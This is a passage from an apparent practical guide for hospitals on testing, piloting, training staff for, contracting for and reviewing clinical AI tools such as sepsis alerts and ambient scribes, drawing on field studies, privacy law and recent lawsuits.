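| Does the output reach the right person in time? | It goes to the nurse who had the patient before a bed move | The draft appears after the doctor has replied |
| Is its meaning clear? | A nurse reads a score of 60 as a 60% risk | The doctor can't tell which sentences come from old notes |
| What should the user do next? | "Assess patient" leaves open whether to call a doctor | The draft promises a blood test that nobody has ordered |
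| What does it displace? | The nurse breaks off a medicine round | The doctor reads the draft and skims the patient's own message |

Tools already in use often have these faults. *Health Care Professionals' Experience of Using AI* (Ayorinde, 2024) reviewed 25 studies of staff who worked with machine-learning tools, and at least five of the studies covered sepsis alerts. In many of the studies, staff worried about not understanding the output or the reasons for it. Some staff thought the tool improved their decisions, some said it only confirmed what they already believed, and others found it useless.

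### The Thai eye-screening study

The best-known case of an accurate tool that was hard to use comes from Thailand. The health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness if found late. But the country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retina specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, who could take up to 10 weeks to reply. Google Health's deep-learning system detected the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could, in principle, give a result in under 10 minutes.

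Google put its deep learning system into 11 clinics. Over eight months, its researchers visited regularly to interview nurses and watch them screen patients. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes a conflict between the image quality the model required and what busy clinics could produce. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* gives the numbers.

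The developers had trained the model on high-quality images and designed it to reject poor ones to protect its accuracy. But nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the model rejected more than a fifth of their images. Patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone who had no car or couldn't miss work. Some nurses saw no disease in a rejected image and thought the trip unnecessary. Nurses also lost time retaking or editing images.

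The system also had to upload each image for processing, and several clinics had poor internet connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only 10 of them in the first two hours.

An accuracy figure can leave out all of this. Suppose nurses take 1,000 images, and the tool rejects 210 and correctly grades 95% of the other 790. Its reported accuracy is 95% if the rejected images are excluded, but only about 750 of the 1,000 images, or 75%, got a correct answer. Excluding them is common. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites an earlier review in which nearly 31 studies had left ungradable images out of their results.

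Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that Google's team changed the procedure during the study so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images alongside the patient's medical records, instead of the clinic automatically referring the patient. The tool also helped nurses identify a positive result immediately and refer the patient sooner, and one nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own.

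Google staff did the research and published findings that were awkward for the company. However, they relied on observation and interviews without a comparison group, so the study can't show how many patients missed care because of a rejected image.

### What has followed

Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested the system on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. For sight-threatening disease, its sensitivity was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who also read every image, and specificity was almost the same (95.4% and 95.5%). The clinics screened these patients between December 2018 and March 2020, before the field study came out, so the 2022 results don't show that Google had fixed the earlier problems. Together, the two studies show that a tool can find more disease than specialists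 do while nurses struggle to use it.

Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* has since reported more than 200,000 screenings with the tool, and Google Research says patients can get a result in as little as two minutes. Other eye-screening tools have done well when patients can get the result during a visit they are already making. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* describes a randomised trial in young people with diabetes in which all of those offered AI screening at their diabetes appointment completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those who received a referral and education. In Rwanda, giving patients immediate AI-supported results raised attendance at referral appointments from 39.6% to 51.5%.

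Image quality is still a problem. At Temple University in Philadelphia, photographs from nine primary care sites were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics, according to MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images*. Drawing on fieldwork in Nepal, Shakya, Adhikari and colleagues (2025) recommend in *From Development to Deployment of AI-assisted Telehealth and Screening* that software check each image as staff take it, before the patient leaves.

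A New Zealand pilot had similar problems. It brought mobile cameras to seven primary care practices serving Pacific communities and trained lay health workers to use them. Dobson, Jin and Whittaker (2026) report in *Implementation of artificial intelligence in healthcare in Aotearoa New Zealand* that the AI could not use images that weren't exact, so some patients might have to come back. The workers needed several weeks of side-by-side help, more than the team had planned. Old hospital software could not share images between services, and staff had to enter each patient's next screening date by hand. Dobson and colleagues, who helped run the project, think a full launch without the pilot would probably have failed.

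### Mapping the work and simulating cases

A hospital can find many of these faults before any patient is involved. The team starts by mapping the current workflow. For the sepsis alert, an observer follows nurses through day and night shifts and records who notices that a patient is getting worse, whom they tell and how, and how long each step takes. The team then draws the same map with the alert added and sees that the alert appears on a desktop computer while the nurse is at a bedside. Dobson and colleagues say that teams often discover incompatible systems only when they compare the old and new steps in detail. *Development, Implementation, and Assessment of a Computer Decision Support System* describes a team that began even earlier, mapping the gaps in existing care before deciding what its warfarin dosing tool should do.

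Clinicians then work through simulated cases in a test copy of the record system. Each nurse might have 12 patients. The alert works correctly for eight, goes off for two who are well, and fails to go off for two who are plainly ill. The nurses know that the tool can be wrong but not how often. A doctor testing the drafting tool would get some drafts with a wrong dose or a missing allergy. If every simulated output is correct, the test can only show whether users are able to follow the tool.

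Participants think aloud, which means that they say what they are looking at, what they take it to mean and what they plan to do. The observer doesn't help or correct them. A nurse who says "62, so it's more likely than not" has revealed a misunderstanding that might not show in her actions, because she would have checked the patient anyway. Talking slows people down, so the team should time them on a separate set of cases. It records:

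- whether the user opened the right patient's chart;
- the time until the user noticed the output, and until the right action;
- each wrong output that the user accepted, and each correct one that the user dismissed;
- every point at which the user asked for help or invented a workaround.

The more testers a team has, the rarer the faults it is likely to find. If a fault affects a share *p* of users, the chance that at least one of *n* testers runs into it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Five testers have an 87% chance of revealing a fault that affects one user in three, but only a 41% chance for one that affects one in ten. With 20 testers, the chance of finding the rarer fault rises to 88%. Five are enough for a first round on an early version, but a high-tier tool needs more, including night staff and people who dislike the idea of the tool.

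The team should then fix the tool's problems before writing training to compensate for them. If nurses misread the score as a percentage, changing the label will work better than teaching them not to. The second round of testing needs new participants, because the first group already knows where the errors are.

### The small live pilot

In a live pilot, one or two wards use the tool on all shifts for a few weeks while the existing sepsis screening continues. This tests the tool in conditions that simulation can't reproduce, such as a night when two patients deteriorate at once and the printer is broken. The observer measures the time from alert to bedside assessment and asks nurses what they put off in order to respond. Before the pilot starts, the clinical owner should set the conditions for stopping it, for example if nurses fail to open a quarter of the alerts within 30 minutes.

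A pilot on a ward with keen staff and an observer present will usually go better than the full launch, so including a ward that didn't volunteer makes the result more believable.

### What a questionnaire score shows

Many teams finish with a questionnaire, most often the System Usability Scale. Users rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable, such as finding the system easy to use, and the even-numbered ones are unfavourable. The analyst subtracts 1 from each rating of a favourable statement, subtracts each rating of an unfavourable statement from 5, adds up the results and multiplies the total by 2.5. A user who rates every favourable statement 4 and every unfavourable one 2 gets 3 points per statement, for a final score of 10 × 3 × 2.5 = 75.

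The score runs from 0 to 100 but isn't a percentage. The average across many kinds of product is about 68, so 75 is fairly good and 50 is poor. The score is useful for comparing two versions of a tool, or for showing that doctors like it and nurses don't. It is imprecise with few users. If eight nurses' scores have a standard deviation of 15, the 95% confidence interval extends about 13 points on either side of their average.

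Usability scores don't identify what the team needs to fix, and even a score of 85 doesn't show that the tool is safe. Doctors could give a very high score to a drafting tool whose fluent notes they sign without reading. The hospital should therefore report the score alongside the number of planted errors that users caught.

### What DECIDE-AI asks for

DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for the first studies in which an AI decision support tool affects live care. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, Vasey and colleagues developed it with 151 experts from 20 stakeholder groups, and it focuses on clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. Two related guidelines apply to later stages. SPIRIT-AI covers trial protocols and CONSORT-AI covers reports of trial results, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal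 Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*.

*AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reprints the checklist, which has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. To follow it, researchers should describe the intended users as well as the patients, how users learned the system, and where the output enters the care pathway. They should report how often users disagreed with the tool and why, any errors and risks to patients, the usability evaluation results, and how performance changed as users gained experience. They should also give the date and reason for any change to the tool during the study. If Google's team had changed its referral procedure without reporting it, readers could not have known which procedure produced which results.

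A hospital that doesn't plan to publish can still use the DECIDE-AI list as an outline for its pilot report. But DECIDE-AI only covers reporting, so a study that found a tool unusable could still comply with every item.

### How much work an alert creates

Suppose a hospital has 400 inpatients, the sepsis alert goes off for 4% of them each day, and a nurse needs four minutes to check each one:

400 × 0.04 = 16 alerts a day

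16 × 4 minutes = 64 minutes a day

At a positive predictive value of 12%, about two of the 16 alerts are true and 14 are false. The hospital therefore spends about 33 minutes of nursing time per true alert.

Not every true alert helps a patient, because doctors may already be treating the sepsis. If they are already treating nearly four in five of these patients, as in the Michigan test of Epic's first model, this hospital's alert would identify an untreated patient once every two or three days, and finding each one would take about two and a half hours of nursing time. That may well be worthwhile, because sepsis kills quickly.

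Sixty-four minutes a day is little for a whole hospital, but the alerts won't be spread evenly. If half of them come from two wards, each of those wards gets four a day, perhaps all in one evening. The four minutes per alert also leave out the time a nurse takes to find her place again in the medicine round. The hospital can reduce the burden in several ways, shown here with assumed figures that a pilot should replace.

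| Choice | Alerts a day | Nursing time a day | True alerts a day | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the alert as it is | 16 | 64 minutes | 1.9 | 14 false alerts |
| Raise the threshold (18% of alerts correct) | 8 | 32 minutes | 1.4 | Loses a true alert every two days |
| Use it only on the wards with most sepsis (16% correct) | 10 | 40 minutes | 1.6 | The other wards need a different check |
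| Have a remote nurse read each chart for three minutes and pass on six | 16 | 72 minutes, of which 24 at the bedside | Up to 1.9 | The remote nurse may dismiss a true alert |

Raising the threshold saves about 67 minutes for each true alert lost, and restricting the wards saves about 75, so the two are similar on this measure. Restricting the wards is the better choice if manual screening works well on the excluded wards. The remote nurse adds to the total work but spares the ward nurses ten interruptions a day, which may matter more to them than saving time. The chief nursing officer should take part in this decision because her staff will do the work.

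### When designers consult clinicians

Developers often consult clinicians only when the tool is nearly finished. In accounts of 24 clinical AI tools published between 2015 and 2021, five design teams reported consulting clinicians at least three times, seven reported doing so twice, and 12 reported feedback only after they had completed the design. Fifteen of the tools were meant for physicians and four for nurses, although nurses answer many of the alerts in a hospital. The published accounts may leave out informal conversations, and practice may have improved since 2021.

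Choudhury (2022), in *Toward an Ecologically Valid Conceptual Framework for the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, also argues that most studies of healthcare AI had ignored clinicians' mental workload and the settings they work in. By the end of a project, a developer can still change a label or a colour but will be reluctant to change what the model predicts or who receives the result. A hospital should therefore ask the vendor which clinicians it consulted, when, and what it changed as a result. If the vendor can't name any changes, the hospital should expect to find more faults in its own tests.

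### What each role needs to learn

Two proposals, one British and one American-Chinese, divide training differently. The British proposal, from Health Education England (formerly the NHS's training body), sorts the workforce into five groups by what people do with AI. Shapers set national policy and regulation, Drivers lead adoption in a region or hospital, Creators build tools, Embedders install and evaluate them, and Users work with them in care. The proposal's requirements apply to a team as a whole, so no individual has to meet all of them.

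*From Agents to Governance* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes three tiers of skill for clinicians who work with large language models. The first is for all clinical staff and covers writing prompts, supervising agents, checking outputs, protecting privacy and telling patients about AI. The second, for "superusers", adds assessing bias and overall performance. The third is for clinicians who lead governance.

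The roles in this table correspond only roughly to the NHS groups and the 2026 tiers.

| Role | NHS group | 2026 tier | What the person should demonstrate | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End user | User | 1 | Catches a planted error, takes the right next step and can work with the tool off | Ward trainer |
| Ward champion | User | 2 | Explains from a table of counts how many patients the alert misses | Clinical owner |
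| Domain expert | Embedder | 2 | Finds a flaw in a sample label or reference standard | A second expert |
| Technical owner | Embedder | None | Switches the tool off and restores the previous version in the test system | Governance lead |
| AI governance lead | Driver | 3 | Runs a rehearsal from first complaint to suspension | Executive the lead reports to |

The NHS scheme is better for deciding who a hospital needs, because it includes technical staff and managers. But many of its requirements are for "familiarity with" or "understanding of" a subject, which are hard to test. Cao and colleagues describe behaviour an examiner can watch, such as correcting an invented dose in a draft by checking it against the patient's laboratory results. Their first tier suits a doctor who uses a drafting tool better than a nurse who receives a sepsis alert, because the nurse writes no prompts. It also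 doesn't list cognitive bias as a topic, which the NHS scheme does for Users. A hospital could take its roles from the NHS and its tests from Cao and colleagues, though they acknowledge that nobody has yet shown their tiers improve care.

Misra, Keane and Hogg (2024), in *How should we train clinicians for artificial intelligence in healthcare?*, add a group that could easily be left out of both schemes: clinicians who don't use an AI tool themselves but treat patients whose care has involved one. A few hours of basic teaching should be enough for them to understand an AI result in the record and answer a patient's questions. Clinical champions need much more training, and their work typically begins at least two years before a tool goes live.

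### Who provides the training and who checks it

Misra and colleagues say that vendors of AI medical devices have a regulatory duty to train users, but they warn against relying on vendors alone. A vendor can show nurses how to operate the device, but it doesn't know that the hospital's dialysis patients often have abnormal results that set off the alert, or whom nurses should call at night. The clinical owner should add these local details to the training, and nurses who took part in the simulations can help teach them. Cao and colleagues hold the institution responsible for funding training and giving staff protected time for it.

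Training 600 nurses for 45 minutes each takes 450 hours, more than the 389 hours needed to check 16 alerts a day for a year. This is another reason to make the alert clear enough to need little explanation. The hospital can spend the training time on one or two realistic cases in which the tool's output is wrong, instead of a general lecture on AI.

Attendance records don't show whether staff learned anything, so the ward trainer can test them by reusing the simulated cases with different errors, and let staff use the tool unsupervised once they handle the cases correctly. Even those who pass will miss some errors in daily work, so the hospital can't rely on the test alone as a safeguard. The governance lead should keep a list of who has passed, including agency nurses and doctors who rotate every few months, since they are the most likely to encounter the tool without training.

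Cao and colleagues also want simulation training to include sessions with the automation off, because clinicians can lose skills they rarely use. A ward with a sepsis alert could screen by hand for one shift a quarter while another nurse monitors the alert. If the nurses screening by hand miss septic patients the alert flags, they need practice before the next system failure.

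## Checking privacy, security and contract terms

A live pilot of a drafting tool sends real patients' conversations to an outside company, so the hospital has to finish its privacy review before the pilot starts. The review matters most for an ambient scribe, which listens to the consultation and drafts the note. A sepsis alert that runs inside the hospital's own record system is usually easier to review, because it makes no recordings and uses data the hospital already holds.

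### Following one consultation through the tool

Suppose a doctor records a visit on a phone. The phone sends the audio to the vendor, whose software transcribes it. The vendor may pass the transcript to a second company, which runs the language model that drafts the note. The doctor corrects and signs the draft, and the note enters the patient's record. By then, copies of the conversation may exist in several places. The table shows typical possibilities, and the governance lead has to find out which apply.

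| Where the data are | Who may see them | How long they may stay | Other use to ask about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone or room microphone | Whoever holds the device | Until the upload succeeds | Recording before anyone presses start |
| Vendor's servers | Support staff and quality reviewers | Days to months | Improving the product |
| Model provider | Staff who investigate misuse | From no time to several weeks | Training its models |
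| Backups and error logs | Engineers at either company | Sometimes longer than the recording | Fixing faults with real conversations |
| Patient's record | Staff with access to the chart, and the patient | As long as the hospital keeps the record | Billing and research |

A vendor's diagram shows how the system is meant to work. To check whether it works that way, the governance lead can record an invented consultation in which an actor mentions something a real patient is unlikely to say, such as that they have a pet ostrich. The vendor and the model provider then list every copy they hold and everyone who has opened one. The governance lead asks again the day after the deletion date. If an engineer can still find that detail in an error log, the recording hasn't been fully deleted.

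How soon to delete the recording and transcript is a harder decision. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* (last edited June 2026) advises that a hospital could delete both once a clinician has signed off the summary, unless it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. Quick deletion limits what a thief or a curious employee can find, but clinicians who score drafts for omissions need to hear what the patient said. Deletion can also cause trouble in court. *Key Takeaways from the 43rd National HIPAA Summit* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Morgan Lewis, warns of questions about whether the hospital should have preserved the data, especially given what it told patients.

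A reasonable compromise is to delete most recordings within two weeks of sign-off and keep a small random sample for longer, with access limited to fewer people. The hospital also needs a way to stop deletion when a patient complains, and it should tell patients about the sample.

### What US privacy law requires

Under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), the main US health privacy law, a company that handles identifiable patient data on a hospital's behalf is a business associate. The two must sign a business associate agreement, which sets out what the company may do with the data. According to the *Sample Business Associate Agreement Provisions* from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the company must also hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions, give HHS access to its relevant records, and return or destroy the data at the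 end of the contract if feasible.

HIPAA also generally limits uses and disclosures of patient data to the minimum necessary for the purpose. HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement* lists exceptions, including disclosures to a healthcare provider for treatment. A scribe vendor is not a healthcare provider, so the hospital shouldn't assume this exception lets it send the whole chart.

The HIPAA Security Rule covers electronic patient data. The official in charge of enforcing it has said that it applies to AI in the same way as to any other technology, according to Morgan Lewis. In January 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed a much stricter version, which would make encryption and multi-factor login mandatory with few exceptions. This is still only a proposal, but a hospital can write both measures into its contracts now. Final action is projected for July 2027, instead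 of the previous target of May 2026, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). HHS had also planned changes to the Privacy Rule for August 2026, according to Alston & Bird's *HHS Office for Civil Rights Delays Final HIPAA Security Rule Until 2027* (2026), so the hospital's lawyers should check the current text.

### Impact assessments in Europe and the UK

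The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version require a data protection impact assessment before any processing of personal data that is likely to put people at high risk. In the assessment, the organisation explains why it needs the data, how the processing could harm people and how it will reduce those risks. If a high risk remains, the organisation must consult the regulator before starting.

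NHS England's *AI enabled ambient scribing products template DPIA* gives three reasons why a scribe is "highly likely" to need a data protection impact assessment. The scribe usually processes sensitive data on a large scale, it usually involves automated evaluation of personal matters, and the public does not yet understand the technology well. The assessment is most useful while the hospital can still change its plans, for instance by deciding not to use the scribe in the sexual health clinic.

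European and UK law also distinguish the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which follows the controller's instructions. The hospital should be the controller. If the vendor decides a significant part of the purpose, such as using recordings to develop another product, it may become a joint controller. NHS England advises hospitals to make sure that vendors use each patient's data only for that patient's care.

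### Consent to recording

A hospital can comply with HIPAA and still break a law on recording conversations. The HIPAA Journal's *Lawsuit Alleges AI Platform Illegally Recorded Patient-Clinician Conversations* explains that HIPAA does not require patients' consent for an AI scribe if the hospital has a proper business associate agreement with the vendor. But federal and state wiretap laws also apply. Federal law usually allows a recording if one participant agrees, while California and about a dozen other states generally require everyone's consent for a confidential conversation. Alston & Bird call HIPAA "not a complete shield" and advise also telling other people in the room about the recording, since a daughter who has come with her father, for example, may describe her own illness.

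In the UK, a clinician doesn't need explicit consent to use an AI scribe for a patient's own care. NHS England treats consent as implied if the clinician tells the patient about the scribe at the start of the session. A patient who says no withdraws that consent, and the clinician must then write the note another way.

A US hospital whose patients live in several states would do well to ask every patient for consent to record at every visit, because a video visit can involve two states' laws. Asking takes perhaps 20 seconds, or about eight minutes a day for a doctor with 25 patients. Patients also need to know what they are agreeing to. In The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026), several providers described a consent process for recorded mental health sessions that did not explain what happens to the information. A short script can tell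 patients that the tool records the conversation, an outside company processes it, the doctor checks the note, the hospital deletes the recording after a stated time, and they can refuse without losing care.

### Lawsuits over recorded consultations

Patients have sued several US health systems over a scribe made by Abridge. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) describes a proposed class action in San Diego. The plaintiff, Jose Saucedo, said he learned of the recording only when he read the notes of his July 2025 appointment. The notes included a statement that he had been told about the recording and had consented, which he denies. He alleges that the tool inserted such statements automatically, that Abridge's employees could review the audio, and that the clinic told him the file could stay on Abridge's servers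 for about a month.

The complaint estimates that the system may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. Sisson reports in *Does AI belong in the exam room?* that California allows damages of $5,000 per violation. For 100,000 patients at one violation each, damages would total $500 million, although a court might award far less or nothing.

In April 2026, three patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare in federal court under the federal Wiretap Act and California law, but did not allege a HIPAA violation. Health Exec's *How to use ambient AI in healthcare* reported that Abridge is not a defendant and that the case was still at a preliminary stage. In November 2026, *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reported a similar suit under Pennsylvania law.

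Later that month, Van Alstin reported a federal suit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio (*Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*). A parent alleges that nobody told the family the scribe was on, and that Abridge used recordings of children to improve its products. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations.

Two early rulings outside healthcare suggest why a vendor's right to reuse recordings could matter in these cases. In August 2025 a federal judge in California let a case proceed against the maker of an AI that takes pizza orders by phone. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) explains that the judge used a "capability" test to decide whether the company was a third party to the call. Under this test, a vendor counts as a third party if it could use the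 conversation for its own purposes, even if it has not done so. Under the rival "extension" test, a vendor that only serves its client is treated more like the client's tape recorder. Mealey's' *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports that in August 2026 another California judge dismissed some claims against Otter.ai, which transcribes online meetings, but allowed claims of real-time interception and eavesdropping to continue. Neither judge had yet decided whether the company broke the law.

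If other courts adopt the capability test, a contract that forbids reuse will help a hospital more when the vendor also has no technical means of reusing the data.

In *Raphael v. Mantei*, a patient in Washington state also went to court to obtain the audio of a video visit that ended with her doctor withdrawing from her care. On August 7, 2026, a trial court ruled that the recording served an "administrative purpose" and that state law gave her no right to it. Henry calls the ruling a win for physicians in *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, an article for the American Medical Association, which had supported the clinic's position in court. The ruling does not bind other courts. In Britain, by contrast, a patient has a right to a copy while the hospital still has the audio. NHS England tells hospitals to pause deletion when a request arrives and normally to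 respond within a month.

### Why removing names does not always make data anonymous

A vendor may offer to use only de-identified data. HIPAA allows two methods of de-identification. The hospital or vendor can remove 18 types of identifier, including names, voice prints and almost all dates, provided it does not know that the remaining data could identify somebody. Alternatively, a qualified expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small.

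Removing only the name falls well short of either method. In a town of 10,000 people with ages spread evenly over 80 years, there are 2 × 365 × 80 = 58,400 combinations of sex and date of birth, or an average of 0.17 residents per combination. The chance that a given resident's combination is unique is about e^−0.17, or 84%. Anyone with a list of the residents' names, sexes and dates of birth could therefore name most of the patients.

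Conversations are harder to anonymise than tables of data. A transcript may contain no name or date but mention that the patient runs the only bakery in the village and donated a kidney to her brother. Software that searches for names and numbers will miss this, but her neighbours would recognise her. In audio, her voice can also identify her. Under European and UK law, replacing names with codes does not make data anonymous for an organisation that holds the key linking the codes to the names.

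Training can also put private details into a model. The AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* notes that generative models have revealed sensitive training data in response to certain prompts. It recommends removing or replacing identifiers, which can greatly reduce the risk. A clinician can check for this locally by reading 50 supposedly anonymous transcripts and marking any patient a colleague or neighbour could recognise. If she finds none, up to about 6% of transcripts could still identify someone.

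### The terms to settle in the contract

Training on patient data is usually the hardest term to negotiate. A scribe that learns from doctors' corrections may get better at local accents and drug names, which would benefit the hospital. Foley & Lardner's *AI Contracts in Health Care* says that most health AI vendors want some right to train on data, but warns that phrases such as "improving services" are too vague. HIPAA generally requires each patient's authorisation to use their data for anything other than treatment, payment or the hospital's own operations, and a vendor's product development may not count as the hospital's operations. Morgan Lewis' *Healthcare AI Deployment Compliance Through Contracting BAAs and Data Governance* (2026) is stricter, saying that nobody should use protected health information to train general-purpose models.

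The safest default is to forbid the vendor from training models on patient data and to consider any exception in a separate document. The hospital can end most other permissions by ending the contract, but removing one patient's data from a trained model may be impossible. This also weakens the vendor's duty to return or destroy data, which applies only where feasible. A clause that lets the vendor de-identify data needs the same scrutiny, because HIPAA does not protect de-identified data.

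| Term | What the hospital should ask for | A weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary use | Use only to produce this hospital's drafts, keep the service secure and fix its faults | "Improving services" or "analytics" |
| Subcontractors | A list that names the model provider, with notice and a right to object before it changes | "Trusted partners" |
| Audit | The hospital or its auditor may inspect controls and test deletion each year | A security certificate on request |
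| Access logs | A record of each person who opened a recording, available within days | Logs only after a confirmed breach |
| Breach notice | A first report within two days of discovery, then updates | "As required by law" |
| Exit | Return of data in a usable format, then written proof of deletion, including at subcontractors | Deletion "where practicable" |

The standard HIPAA provision on records gives the government access, so a hospital that wants to inspect the vendor has to negotiate that right separately. HIPAA also lets a business associate take up to 60 days to tell the hospital about a breach. The hospital may then have another 60 days to tell patients, so patients might not hear for four months. UK law generally gives a hospital 72 hours to report a serious breach to the regulator after learning of it. The contract should also cover notice of software updates and who pays if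 a patient is harmed.

A supplier's security failure can stop work as well as expose data. The ransomware attack on Change Healthcare in February 2024 disrupted payments and electronic prescriptions at thousands of US practices and hospitals, according to the AMA. Doctors who use an AI scribe should be able to write notes without it on the day it fails.

### Who does what

The end user tells the patient about the recording, asks for consent where the law or the hospital requires it, and turns the tool off if anyone refuses. The consent statement in the note should come from an action the clinician took at that visit, never from an auto-filled template. The end user also removes details about other people that don't belong in the patient's record, and keeps patient data out of unapproved tools.

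The domain expert decides which data the task needs. To draft a visit note, a scribe might need the conversation, the current medicine list and the allergies, but not ten years of psychiatric notes. A tool that drafts a reply about a blood test needs the patient's message, the result and perhaps the previous result. The expert should explain why each item is needed, because vendors often find it simpler to request the whole chart. Too little data can also be dangerous, since a tool without kidney function results may draft unsafe advice about a painkiller.

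The privacy officer can block the contract, but the governance lead is responsible for the agreement once the hospital has signed it. This responsibility includes reviewing access, perhaps every three months. The lead gets a list of every hospital and vendor account that can open recordings, removes access for people who have left or changed jobs, and asks about anyone who opened an unusual number of recordings. NSW Health's *AI system implementation issues and risk mitigation*, a regularly updated Australian evidence brief, includes a similar idea, a registry of each tool's authorised users and the reason for their access.

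The same review can check whether doctors are asking patients for consent. If 20 doctors recorded 8,000 visits and not one patient refused, the doctors may not be asking. With suitable permission, the privacy officer can listen to the first minute of 50 recordings and count how often the doctor explained the tool. A doctor may have explained it before starting the recording, so if the explanation is missing, the officer has reason to talk to the doctor before drawing conclusions.

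### Chatbots the hospital has not approved

A doctor who wants to shorten a referral letter can paste it into a public chatbot in seconds. OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026) states that customers without a business associate agreement may not use its services with protected health information. Staff therefore can't tell from the brand alone whether a tool is safe to use. The doctor's personal account and the hospital's contracted one may look almost the same on screen. Deleting the patient's name from the letter may not be enough to de-identify it.

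Hospitals can't easily find out how often this happens, because staff have a reason not to admit it in a survey and the hospital's network logs don't cover personal phones. An anonymous survey is still worth doing if it asks which tasks people use chatbots for. If half the answers mention discharge letters, the hospital can start by supplying an approved tool for writing them.

A ban costs little and gives staff a clear rule. A hospital can block chatbot websites on its own computers but not on a doctor's phone, and a ban doesn't reduce the paperwork that led the doctor to use a chatbot. A ban can also make chatbot use harder to see, as when Scout's clinicians moved their prompts into personal documents. An approved tool costs money and takes time to review, but it comes with a contract, access controls and logs. The risk is that staff may assume a chatbot approved for letters is also approved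 for choosing a drug dose.

The better policy is to supply an approved tool for the common tasks, list on its opening screen what staff may use it for, and forbid patient data in every other chatbot. Blocking public chatbots makes more sense once the approved tool works well enough that staff don't miss them. This advice rests mainly on reasoning about how staff behave. NSW Health acknowledges that many of the measures in its brief are also theoretical, or come from experts and policy, and have not been tested in real health systems.

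Staff also need to know what to do after a mistake. A nurse who has pasted a patient's details into a public chatbot should tell the privacy officer the same day what she pasted and which account she used. The privacy officer then asks the company to delete the data, decides whether the law requires the hospital to notify the patient, and records what the nurse was trying to do. If the hospital punishes her for an honest first report, other staff will probably not report their own mistakes.

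## Reviewing AI output in daily care

Once a tool has passed these checks, the staff who use it on real patients must decide what to do with each output. A nurse may have four minutes for a sepsis alert, and a doctor may have 20 AI-drafted notes to sign before going home. In experiments, clinicians often let serious AI errors through, and they sometimes seem to reject correct advice. The hospital therefore has to define what a review involves and give staff enough time to do it.

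### Five steps for one output

1. The user checks that the output concerns the right patient and that the hospital approved the tool for this use.
2. If an error could seriously harm the patient, the user forms a view before reading the output, or recalls the view formed at the bedside.
3. The user compares the output with the source data, such as the patient, the laboratory results or the recording of the visit. Another AI summary doesn't count, because it may contain the same error.
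4. The user accepts, edits or rejects the output.
5. The user records the reason when it matters, for example after dismissing a high-risk alert or correcting a dose.

| Step | Sepsis alert | Drafted visit note |
|---|---|---|
| Patient and use | The nurse checks the name and bed, and that the patient is not a child if the hospital tested the alert only on adults | The doctor checks that the draft belongs to this visit and doesn't give the patient her daughter's symptoms |
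| Own view | The nurse looks at the patient's breathing, skin and alertness before opening the score | The doctor recalls the diagnosis, any change of medicine and the follow-up plan |
| Source data | The nurse repeats the vital signs and looks up the latest lactate result | The doctor checks medicines and allergies against the chart, and replays the recording where memory and draft differ |
| Decision | The nurse calls a doctor, or dismisses the alert and sets a time to look again | The doctor corrects and signs the draft, or deletes it and writes a new note |
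| Record | "Fast pulse after physiotherapy, normal when repeated at 14:20" | The doctor reports a serious error even after correcting it |

A clinician who accepts a sepsis alert should assess the patient, as the alert alone is not a reason to give antibiotics. Nurses who dismiss an alert should set a time to check the patient again, because someone who seems well can be very ill less than three hours later. They should also call a doctor about any patient who worries them, whether or not there is an alert. Epic's first sepsis model missed two-thirds of the cases at Michigan Medicine, so the lack of an alert is weak evidence that a patient is well.

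Before reading a drafted note, the doctor should think of what it must contain, as the raters do in local testing. The doctor should check medicines, doses, allergies, new symptoms and the follow-up plan line by line, and can read the rest more quickly. The doctor should also read a patient's portal message before reading the drafted reply. A reply that confirms an appointment needs only a glance at the name, date and time.

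### How often reviewers miss errors

In the best-known experiment on automation bias, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI that the radiologists believed was a new product (2023, described in Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*). Each suggestion gave a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

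| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% |

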